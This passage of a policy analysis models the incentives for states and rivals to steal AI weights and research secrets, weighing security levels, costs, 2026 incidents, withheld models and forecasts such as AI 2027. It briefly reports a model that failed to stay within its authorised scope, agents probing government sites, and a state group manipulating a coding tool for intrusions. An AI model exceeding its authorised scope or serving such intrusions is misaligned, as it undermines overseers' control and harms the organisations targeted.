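An attacker who wants everything must then break into each compartment separately. In the invented example used throughout, a taker that is twelve months behind expects to gain $565 million. Suppose that it needs material from two compartments, and that each requires its own operation with a 30% chance of success, a cost of $10 million and a 50% chance of identification. The chance that both succeed is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and the chance that someone identifies the taker at least once is 75%. The gain becomes

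0.09 × $2,250 million − $20 million − 0.75 × $200 million = $32.5 million

which is a reduction of 94%. The protection is much weaker if one compartment contains most of what the taker wants. That may be common, since a few secrets seem to be worth far more than the rest.

AI can also undermine compartments within a laboratory, because an internal assistant with access to all the code may reveal one team's secrets to another. Security staff at leading AI companies told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that this was a growing concern. A laboratory could restrict what the assistant can read, but that would make it less useful.

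### What the highest levels would cost

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practice that costs little. At SL3, staff begin to notice the restrictions, because they have to label documents, use only company devices for research and accept monitoring for unusual behaviour. Defence contractors already work under similar rules.

Protecting insights at SL4 would change how a laboratory operates, with strict travel rules, reviews of publications, and remote work only from approved fixed locations. Researchers would also have to give up AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. SL5 bans remote work on protected insights and may require staff to live on or next to the site. Only people with a national security clearance, or an equivalent check, could see the most sensitive insights. Researchers in the most secret compartments could not work in any others, which is a particular problem in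 AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

Neither study estimates how much these rules would slow research, and only one member of the 2026 panel had expertise in AI research. If strict security slowed the leading laboratory by 20%, the laboratory would lose 2.4 months of its lead each year, and a six-month lead would disappear in two and a half years without any theft. This calculation assumes that followers keep up their own pace, but they would probably slow down too, because they learn from the leader. Even so, a laboratory with a short lead could lose more from extreme security than from an occasional theft.

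The financial cost could also be very large. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, though he stressed that this estimate was not well calibrated. A third would be $3 billion a year for a company that spends $9 billion. RAND's upper limit for an OC5 operation is $1 billion spread over several years. Such a company would therefore spend more than the attacker, although the same defences would also stop less capable attackers.

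If only one company accepts such costs, it falls behind its competitors. Ladish concluded that commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and a few of them to SL4, but probably not to SL5. The 2026 panel disagreed about the strictest measures, though more over priorities than facts. Most experts on both sides accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a given company's secrets were worth the expense.

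Laboratories need to start some security preparations early, even if they never end up using them. Secure buildings, vetting and supplier checks can take years to put in place, so a company that waits until its models are clearly valuable to a foreign state will lack them for some time. This favours a thief who acts soon after there is suddenly more to steal.

### Where laboratories stand

In his talk, Ladish guessed that most laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. A more recent assessment, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminal groups and insiders but not states.

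Companies' own policies are consistent with that. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy promised strong protection of weights against most attackers, but excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's framework has recommended roughly SL4 only for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve developers, lists weight security as a shared element, but this does not cover training methods that employees describe to friends.

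A promise to pause development when security is inadequate would make a company's safety policy harder to ignore, because the company would have to improve its defences before continuing. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, urged Anthropic to restore the commitments to pause that it had weakened in the latest version of its policy. It also credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits. Without published security audits, outsiders have to rely mostly on companies' statements and on the incidents that become public.

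Those incidents suggest code and messages have weaker protection than weights. The July 2026 break-in at OpenAI's main code repository was small enough to count as an OC2 attack, and SL2 should stop most of those. One success does not prove OpenAI was below SL2, particularly since the researchers had an AI assistant for work that would otherwise have needed more people. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access the company had given a contractor. Such access lets people use a model only until the company shuts them out, which is worth much less than a copy of the weights.

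OpenAI has changed its security since August 2026, reportedly moving engineers to security work among other steps. These changes probably make large thefts of code harder, but nobody outside the company has published a test of how much harder. The most plausible estimate is SL3 for weights and a lower level for insights.

Whether that is enough depends on which attackers a laboratory needs to stop. The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argued that SL3 was appropriate for the models of its time, mainly because criminals might steal the weights and then publish them. That argument does not cover a state that wants a secret copy for itself. Against a state, SL3 might add some months of work, but by definition it does not reliably keep out an OC4 operation.

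### Whether a laboratory can keep out a superpower

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that companies should have enough security to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who want to publish a model out of conviction, but should not try to make themselves secure against superpowers. They think closing every route open to a rival superpower could take years of extreme effort and would make the country that tried it less competitive.

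Hendrycks and colleagues are mainly concerned about staff. At most American AI companies, they write, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would send their skills abroad, possibly to the country the company feared. The remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that even these measures would fail, and that they would increase tension between states.

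They also consider theft by a superpower less dangerous than publication. A rival government that steals a model has reasons to keep it from terrorists, but nobody can take back weights published online. Spying is even useful in their wider strategy. They want the major powers to deter each other from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, so each side must know what the other is building. Readers who reject that strategy have less reason to tolerate espionage.

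History partly supports their pessimism. Ladish points out that China stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, even though the American government had strong reasons to protect them. The attackers got in through less secure companies among the aircraft's many contractors, and AI laboratories also depend on many suppliers. RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and said reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. But its experts disagreed widely about the strongest attackers. Some thought measures close to SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

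The staffing argument is weaker for weights than for insights. A laboratory could limit direct access to the weights to a few dozen vetted people and let everyone else use the model through restricted software. Some of RAND's experts considered such a limit essential, though others called it unnecessary or unworkable. Researchers who lost access to insights, however, could contribute much less.

A defence can also be worthwhile even if a determined superpower could eventually defeat it. Ladish thinks the most capable states can break into almost any target, but that doing so is expensive. When an attack exploits an unreported software flaw, the victim may discover the flaw and the software's maker may then repair it. Acquiring another such flaw can cost millions of dollars, so even these states have to choose their targets.

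Delaying a taker may be worth even more than raising its costs. In the example, a taker that is six months behind gains $115 million if it needs three months to obtain the model and get it working. If better security raised that to six months, the taker would gain no time and lose $110 million. With the same six-month delay, a taker that is twelve months behind would still gain $340 million. Partial defence therefore becomes less effective if the leaders pull further ahead of their followers.

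Each independent layer of security should also lower the chance that an attempted theft succeeds. RAND's benchmarks require two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped half the attempts that reached it, 25% would get through at SL3, about 6% at SL4 and 0.4% at SL5. Real layers are less independent, since one corrupt administrator might bypass several. Still, a laboratory that reached SL4 could force a state to use one of its few top-priority operations or choose another target.

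A defender can also make the stolen item less useful. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce that they have hidden weaknesses in their weights, whether or not this is true. A thief who believed this would need time to test the model and might never trust it with sensitive work. In the formula, this raises d and lowers u even if the theft succeeds.

Governments can also try to raise the penalty (F). In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 specialists from industry, government and elsewhere ranked possible improvements. They rated a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. According to the study, states pose threats that no company can handle alone. Some of its contributors work for a firm that sells security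 services to AI laboratories and governments, and they disclose that the firm could profit from several of the recommendations. That interest is less of a problem for the top-ranked item, because deterrence is a government task.

### How AI changes the cost of attack and defence

Both sets of ratings predate the AI hacking results of 2026. The attacker classes are based on how many people and how much money an attacker has, but a small group with a good model may now be able to do what used to take a large one. AISI's 32-step test attack on a simulated network would take an expert about 20 hours, so a hundred such attacks would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one expert. A model that could complete them reliably could run many at once.

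AISI estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking ability. If the gap stays that small, attackers who are denied a company's best model can usually download a similar one within months, provided they have the chips to run it. But a simulated network doesn't fully represent a laboratory whose staff watch for intruders and respond.

AI affects rich and poor thieves differently. In the example of a state six months behind, cutting the operation's cost from $10 million to $1 million adds only $9 million to the state's expected gain, while raising the chance of success from 30% to 45% adds about $113 million. States therefore benefit mainly if AI makes their attacks succeed more often. A criminal group that could never have raised $10 million benefits more from the lower cost, because it can now afford to try.

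Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that many developers anticipate in their frameworks capabilities that could shift the balance in favour of attackers. The frameworks do not show that this shift has happened. The Forum is an industry body, and its members' warnings also draw attention to how powerful their products are.

The same tools help defenders. OpenAI paid $6,500 to the researchers who broke in, a very low price for learning how an intruder could reach its main code repository. Gekker and colleagues expect AI to help companies write safer code and check large systems for flaws. But they warn that AI can produce faulty software faster than people can, so a company that uses it carelessly may create more weaknesses than it removes.

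AI could raise an attacker's costs by shortening the time that an unreported software flaw stays usable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million per flaw and a 2017 estimate that flaws are publicly disclosed an average of 6.9 years after an attacker discovers them. At the top price, a flaw that lasts 6.9 years costs about $360,000 per year of use. If defenders with AI found it within a year, the cost would rise to at least $2.5 million per year. But AI also makes it cheaper for attackers to find new flaws, and nobody has yet shown which effect is larger.

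Defenders get the best models first, so a laboratory can search its own code with a new model months before attackers can download anything comparable. This helps only if the laboratory fixes the flaws it finds in that time, and the AI companies' backlog of thousands of newly found vulnerabilities suggests that fixing them takes longer than finding them.

AI hacking also does little to change the route that worried the 2026 panel most, because better software cannot stop an employee from explaining a method in conversation. If AI eventually makes networks much harder to enter, thieves will have a stronger reason to recruit insiders. If it makes networks easier to enter, a state may prefer hacking, because a recruit might confess or be working for the other side.

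## How higher stakes, withheld models and automated research change the prize

How strong a laboratory's defences need to be depends on how much there is to gain from defeating them. In the formula, the gain comes mainly from v, the monthly value of a capability, and the length of the head start in months. Both probably grew in 2026, though much of the evidence comes from companies that benefit from looking valuable.

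### Revenue and valuations

Sales at the leading companies have grown quickly. Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the third quarter of 2026 it had $16.96 billion (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026), or about $5.65 billion a month, roughly 15 times the monthly average for 2025. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), but the two companies have counted revenue differently.

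A thief would capture only a small part of such sums. Suppose a tenth of Anthropic's revenue depends on its lead over followers, and let v be that tenth. With a six-month lag and the other numbers from the invented example, the thief would have lost $93 million at Anthropic's average 2025 revenue, but would gain $144 million at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The 10% is a guess, and it may fall as more competitors offer similar models.

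Revenue is also a poor measure of profit. Anthropic had about $5 billion in computing costs in the third quarter. OpenAI's operating loss was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, while Anthropic lost $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). And revenue is a poor guide to what a model is worth to a thief who wants it for spying or weapons research.

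The commercial value of a model can also change within weeks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales rose sharply after it launched GPT-6 in September but stalled in October and November, largely because customers were less impressed by GPT-6.2. It puts annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, so outsiders can't be sure of the revenue figures. Someone who steals a model before its release doesn't know whether customers will like it.

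Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November, counting stock options and restricted shares, and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round. These valuations reflect hopes of future profit from staff, customers, computing contracts and models that don't exist yet, none of which a thief gets by copying one model. High valuations also raise the penalty F for a laboratory that considers stealing from a rival, because it has more to lose if it is identified as the thief.

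Anthropic's stock-market listing has, however, created a way to make money from its secrets without chips. Someone who knew about an unreleased model or a serious security failure before other investors could try to profit from the movement in share price. Anthropic's shares at one point fell below their listing price of $83 and then rose to 45% above it. An investor who bought $10 million of shares at the listing price and sold them at the later price would have made $4.5 million. The risk that someone would trade on the company's secrets is an inference from how stock markets work. Trading on stolen information is illegal, and none of the known cases at AI laboratories involves it.

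### Military and cyber uses

Governments have shown strong interest in having the best models. In June 2026 the American defence department announced that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider" and would offer its forces a range of systems, according to Fortune (2026). If several companies supply the military, a foreign spy who wants to know what American forces use has more targets and can start with the least protected.

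Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking. The company, which is not a neutral source on this subject, argues that a government could put a new capability of this kind into use in weeks. If so, d (the delay before a stolen model works) may be short for a military thief.

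The paper also reports that the developers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. A state with the same model could have looked for such bugs to exploit them. But a model's value for hacking falls as defenders use it to repair flaws first.

States can also use leading models without stealing them. Anthropic says that in September 2025 a Chinese state-backed group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. Zhou (2026), in *The China Clause*, cites this account from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing and notes that the attribution is the company's own. If the attribution is correct, the group got a capable hacking tool for the price of some accounts. Stealing the weights would mainly have freed the group from Anthropic's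 monitoring.

Anthropic also tells investors that its weights are high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it warns that spies might get jobs under false identities and that outsiders might pressure its employees to share data. These warnings are weak evidence that either has happened, because companies going public usually list many risks. But Anthropic's 93-page list is unusually long. SpaceX's was 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

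### Models kept from the public

Several times in 2026, laboratories had a strong model that the public could not use. In April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In June, the US Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions, as Zhou recounts. In September, OpenAI initially released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations. Later that month, it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Google was still evaluating Gemini 4 Argon when thezvi wrote about Anthropic's filing.

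Withholding a model rules out distillation. Replication also becomes harder, because rivals have no product to test for clues to how it works. The published lags start when a leading model comes out, so they miss the time the developer has already been using it. If followers make no progress towards a capability until they see it in public,

lag behind the internal model = months held back + lag behind the released model

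The table applies this to the invented example, with a follower that takes four months to match a released model.

| Months held back | Lag behind the internal model | Gain from stealing it when it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | −$35 million |
| 1 | 5 months | +$40 million |
| 3 | 7 months | +$190 million |
| 6 | 10 months | +$415 million |

Even a short delay can therefore make theft worthwhile. Under a June 2026 executive order, developers can choose to let the government test powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*. A laboratory that delayed a release by the full 30 days would move from the first row to the second. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune that government intervention has a "chilling effect" on research, and OpenAI may now hesitate before shipping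 its next model.

The table probably overstates the effect, because followers do their own research while the leader keeps its model private. Followers may also keep their own models private, and Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be moving away from open release. If a follower and a leader both hold back their models for three months, the lag between their internal models is still four months, and the follower has no more reason to steal than before. The follower's private model does not help a taker that depends on free downloads.

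AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a follower can reach the frontier only by stealing internal models, not by waiting to steal them after release. It is right that stealing a model earlier saves time. Suppose a laboratory keeps a model to itself for three months and a thief needs three months to get a copy working. A thief who takes the model as soon as it is finished can use it from the day of its public release, while one who waits for the release can use it only three months after that. But even the faster thief is behind the laboratory, which will have been using the model for three months by its release and may be well into training the next one.

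A withheld model can also be worth less to a thief than a released one. The developer may have withheld it because it does not behave reliably, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, and a thief would have the same problem with fewer people who understand the model. A thief who took GPT-6.1 Astra in late September and needed three months to put it to use would not have had it working by early December, when OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.2.

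Keeping a model inside the company also reduces the number of people who can reach it, which should lower p, the chance of success. Sharing the model with partners reduces that advantage, as the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through a contractor illustrates. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the leading companies' security is not good enough for the capabilities of the models they use internally, which would mean that laboratories are keeping their most valuable models behind security built for less valuable ones.

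The June restrictions may also have given foreign governments, including friendly ones, a new reason to want their own copy of a model. They learned that Washington could cut them off for a time from a model their agencies or companies relied on. A government that worries about this can lawfully use an open-weight model instead, and an ally would risk a great deal by stealing one. Still, a copy that nobody else can switch off has some value even to a government that can normally buy access.

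### AI that does AI research

A model that speeds up research is worth more to a rival laboratory than its sales suggest, because the rival can use it to build better models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. The company had not seen a sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

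In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

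All of these figures come from the companies, which have reasons to exaggerate. thezvi interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that automating its own research is its core business plan and that it will lose to rivals if this fails. A company with that plan would want investors to think it was succeeding, but it would not invent the lack of a sustained doubling to impress them. Leading a quarter of the work is also compatible with a modest gain in speed, if the hardest parts still have to wait for people or experiments.

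#### The value of a month's lead

When the leader moves faster, each month of lag represents more progress. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research everywhere and followers stay four months behind. Those four months then represent eight months of progress at today's pace. If v rises in proportion, from $500 million to $1 billion a month, a theft that would lose $35 million today would gain $40 million.

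If only the leader speeds up, the lag grows as well. Suppose a follower is four months behind and keeps to today's pace while the leader moves twice as fast. After six months, the leader has made twelve months of progress at today's pace and the follower six, so the follower would need ten months, rather than four, to reach the leader's current position by itself. Stealing the leader's model would then be worth $415 million, even at the original v.

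Followers can also use AI in their research, including models they buy from the leaders or download for free. But the leaders have the best models first and more chips to run them on. In April 2026, in the Epoch AI essay on followers with little computing power, Anson Ho described the gains from using AI in research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing. He expected that to change in the next few years, and thought the capability gap could then widen even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

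#### A shorter shelf life

Faster progress also makes a stolen model obsolete sooner. Suppose a laboratory replaces its best model every six months, and a thief gets a copy working three months after the model's release. The thief then has the laboratory's best model for three months. If the laboratory replaced its models every three months, the copy would be out of date the day it started working. The theft might still be worthwhile, because the copy could be better than anything the thief could build, but the thief would not catch up with the laboratory.

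A spy who keeps access can take each new model as it appears. After the first theft, the spy's employer already has the necessary machines and software, so putting each later model to use might take only a month. If the leading laboratory produced a new model every three months, the employer would have its best model for two months out of every three. Fast progress therefore favours a recruited employee or an undetected intrusion over a single theft. It also gives the spy a reason to be discreet, because copying terabytes of weights could end the access, whereas a short description of each new method might not attract attention.

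Automation may make those descriptions easier to obtain and to use. Unlike researchers, who keep much of their know-how in their heads, an AI system that runs experiments usually leaves written records of what it tried, what failed and what it did next. If AI leads more of the research, more of the know-how will be in files that an intruder can copy and another AI system can follow. No laboratory has published evidence on this. A laboratory could delete the records or tightly restrict access to them, but deletion would hamper researchers, who often need old results.

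#### Thieves with too few chips

Banerjee illustrates the value of internal models with a hypothetical GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's research five times as fast. In his example, a country that stole the model could speed up its own research just as much and more easily overtake the leader. But running enough copies to speed up a laboratory, and then testing their ideas, would take a great many chips.

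Suppose that the thief has a tenth of the chips and gets a tenth of the extra speed, so that its research becomes 1.4 times as fast. In six months, the leader makes 30 months' worth of progress at today's pace. The thief makes 8.4 months' worth, which is 2.4 more than it would have made without the theft, but it ends up much further behind the leader than when it started. This may understate the thief's gain, because the first thousand copies of a model probably help more than the next thousand. If so, a small laboratory might get well over a tenth of the benefit.

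The difference in chips may be even larger for a state that relies on its own factories. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese developers also smuggle in American chips and rent others abroad, so they have more computing power than Huawei's output alone would give them.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes how a thief could partly get around the chip shortage by using a stolen internal model to train smaller ones that need fewer chips. This would help most with products and military systems, where one small model can do a fixed job many times. It would help less with research, because testing the small models' ideas would still require large experiments.

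Stealing a model is also risky for the thief. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns that a model that helps build its successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. A rival that used a stolen model in its own research could inherit these flaws, or ones the victim had planted, without the records that might help it find them.

### Pauses

Pausing training has the opposite effect to withholding a finished model, because the leader stops moving ahead. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it halted their training again until it could add safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. These were short pauses by one company, and no published measurement shows how they affected its lead.

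If a follower is four months behind and keeps working while the leader pauses for two months, the gap shrinks to two months. In the example, stealing a model takes three months to bring any benefit, so a follower two months behind would gain no time and lose $110 million on average. Such a pause therefore weakens the incentive to steal the leader's next model.

If the leading laboratory pauses its research, anything a thief has already taken stays useful for longer. With a two-month pause, a copy of the leader's best model that would have been out of date in three months stays current for five. A state that steals the model just before a pause could equal the leader for those two months, and could move ahead if it used the model to continue the research that the leader had stopped. The leader can reduce this risk by using the pause to repair its security, as OpenAI appears to have done to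 some extent.

According to thezvi, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but does not intend to slow development unless the whole industry does. If one laboratory slowed down while others continued, spies would have less reason to target its new work and more reason to target the laboratories that moved ahead.

### Agreements between the United States and China

In September 2026 the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a dialogue between the two countries on advanced AI, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Neither limits what laboratories may build or makes a stolen model less useful. Better communication might slightly lower the incentive to spy, if a government can find out about an accident by asking.

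Anthropic supports talks with China on safety but thinks they work best if the United States has a large lead. It hopes tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the invented example, a 12-month lag makes theft worth $565 million and a 24-month lag makes it worth almost $1.5 billion. If a lack of chips cut the usable share of the capability from a half to a tenth, those values would fall to $25 million and $205 million. If the policy succeeds, it will therefore probably make American laboratories more attractive targets. None of the three policies Anthropic recommends in the paper deals with protecting weights from theft.

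An agreement that actually limited AI development would change what spies look for. Once followers had reached the limit on their own, they would gain little by stealing permitted models. But each government would want to know whether the other was secretly exceeding the limit. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is cheating, and would lose $10 billion if it failed to notice. A spy who could reliably reveal the truth in time would save it $2 billion on average. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations anyway, the spy would save it only another $200 million. An agreement that nobody can verify may encourage more espionage than one with good inspections.

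Inspections require laboratories to be less secret, which creates new risks. An inspector who can check whether a company has trained a forbidden model may also learn how it trains the permitted ones. States could try to recruit inspectors or place their own people among them, and could try the same with the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. An agreement could reduce this risk by letting inspectors see measurements, such as how much computing power a data centre has used, but not the weights or the training methods.

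## Scenarios, expert polls and forecasting questions

Since 2024, several people close to the AI laboratories have published forecasts of what foreign states will steal from the laboratories and when. The predicted thefts are hard to check because most of the dates have not yet arrived and a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet. The forecasters' assumptions about incentives are easier to check against what happened in 2025 and 2026.

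### Aschenbrenner's prediction of leaks to China

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had left OpenAI, published a series of essays called Situational Awareness. He predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. He also wrote that within a few years such algorithmic secrets would matter more than having a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger.

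The second claim comes from extrapolating a trend. Aschenbrenner assumed that better methods make computing power about 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times as effective each year. A laboratory that kept all its improvements secret for two years would then get ten times as much out of its chips as a rival that had found none, and a hundred times as much after four years. He thought American chip controls raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold, so one year of leaked methods would cancel out the effect of the controls.

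He expected secrets to become more valuable because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods. They were also working on reinforcement learning and computer-generated training data, which he thought they would need once they ran out of human text. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would not help China much. Weights would matter once a model could do AI research, because a thief could use it to automate its own research. He concluded that secrets needed strong protection years before weights did.

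Aschenbrenner also discussed why companies protected their secrets so badly. A security measure that slows research by 10% may hurt a company whose competitors are less careful, even if the country would be better off with slightly slower progress that stays secret. He still thought secrecy was possible, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of a given breakthrough, and some trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

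Nobody can properly score Aschenbrenner's prediction of leaks, because he did not define a key breakthrough and a leak in conversation leaves no public trace. The best candidate for such a breakthrough is the method behind reasoning models, which relies on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, seven months after the essays appeared, so China had this breakthrough earlier than he predicted. But there is no public evidence of a leak, and DeepSeek may have worked out the method after OpenAI's o1 showed that it was possible.

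China's continued closeness to the frontier is also weak evidence of leaks. Suppose that China had a 90% chance of staying this close if American breakthroughs leaked, and a 70% chance if they did not. Someone who initially thought a leak was 50% likely should then raise their estimate only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) ≈ 56%.

The claim about the size of the advantage is a little easier to test. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, as an earlier calculation assumed, a 16-fold shortage alone would put China about 15 months behind. A lag of six and a half months corresponds to a shortage of only 3.3-fold, which leaves a factor of about five to explain. Leaked methods may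 account for some of it. Distillation, published research and benchmark scores that overstate what Chinese models can do probably account for some too, as does the spread of American computing power over more customers and competing laboratories. On these rough figures, leaks have so far been worth less to China than a cluster ten times as large would have been. However, Aschenbrenner was writing about the following few years, and his largest figures assume that secrets build up over a long time.

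### The AI 2027 security forecast

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is a detailed story about AI that automates its own development. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team made the scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail. They thought specific hypotheses were useful even if a particular one was unlikely. A wrong detail therefore counts against the scenario less than a mistake in its reasoning.

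Dean made the security forecast, extending RAND's five security levels by rating the protection of weights and of secrets separately. A company meets a given level for secrets if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from obtaining more than one of the ten most useful kilobytes of information from the past month. The table gives his forecasts, including how many OpenBrain employees have access to key secrets and how many of them are leaking to China.

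| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent, secrets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenBrain staff with access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Staff leaking to China | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

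In the text, Dean dates OpenBrain's top level of protection for secrets to 2028, slightly later than in his table.

The forecast depends heavily on incentives. Dean saw little reason for Chinese or American companies to invest in security in 2025. Chinese companies published their weights and followed the leaders, while American companies gained more from giving staff easy access than from guarding models that had close equivalents online. Dean expected this to change in 2026, when models would begin to speed up AI research and a six-month lead could grow by itself. American companies would then restrict the fast internet connections out of their data centres. China would begin merging its AI companies into one national effort around mid-2026 and would tighten security because it feared American sabotage.

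In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in early 2027. The American government finds out within a month and helps the company improve its security. Dean estimates that going from security level 3 to level 5 would take about 12 months, even with the government treating it as a top priority.

Secrets take longer to protect. Dean thought that in 2025 a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to obtain important insights. As AI does more of the research, OpenBrain can eventually cut the number of people with access from 2,000 to 100, and the last Chinese source loses access. Automated research may leave more know-how in files, but having fewer people who can pass those files on partly offsets that risk.

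Dean assumed that about 0.5% of the staff with access were compromised in 2024, which roughly matches the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. He raised the rate to 1% for 2026 to reflect China's growing interest. The wartime figure is a weak basis for an estimate because the motives seem to differ. Klaus Fuchs, for instance, spied out of communist conviction, whereas the known AI cases seem to have more to do with careers and money.

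#### The workshop polls

Dean drew on anonymous polls from two workshops for some of his numbers. At the first, in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of 30 participants answered.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state will most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030 | 21 | 4 | 2 |
| No AI company will achieve SL5 for its weights without strong legal pressure and government help | 17 | 5 | 5 |
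| If AI security became its top defence priority, with over $100 billion, the government could bring a whole frontier project to SL5 in under six months | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed with the first statement, not the probability they gave to a theft. A respondent could have agreed whether they thought a theft was 55% likely or certain. People who attend workshops on AI security are also more likely than others to think that security is inadequate.

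The second workshop took place online in January 2025 and had only ten participants. They gave a 51% chance that a government project with 200 top American researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government selected people to avoid this. For a Chinese project the figure was 32%. If employees are independent of one another, 51% implies that each has a 0.36% chance of being compromised, because

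1 − 0.9964²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51.

That is somewhat below Dean's 0.5% to 1%, but he was mostly forecasting for companies that vet their staff less strictly. At his peak rate of 1%, a group of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one compromised person.

The participants thought some events in the scenario were less likely than not. They gave a 47% chance that the American government would learn of a 2027 theft of weights within a month, and a 42% chance that a very large data centre such as OpenAI's Stargate would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised both estimates because the scenario assumes faster progress and more government involvement than the participants may have had in mind. If the two events were independent, the poll would imply a 0.47 × 0.42 ≈ 20% chance of both. But they are probably related, since a government that noticed a theft would try harder to prevent another.

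#### Why China steals weights only once

In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 but not its two successors. The team considered this choice a toss-up and had two main reasons for it. After the first theft, OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft more expensive and, above all, slower. China was also only two or three months behind by then, so it would gain little from a second theft. The formula for the gain from theft supports this reasoning. If copying the weights takes three months and the thief could match the model by itself in two or three, the theft gives no head start, however valuable the model is.

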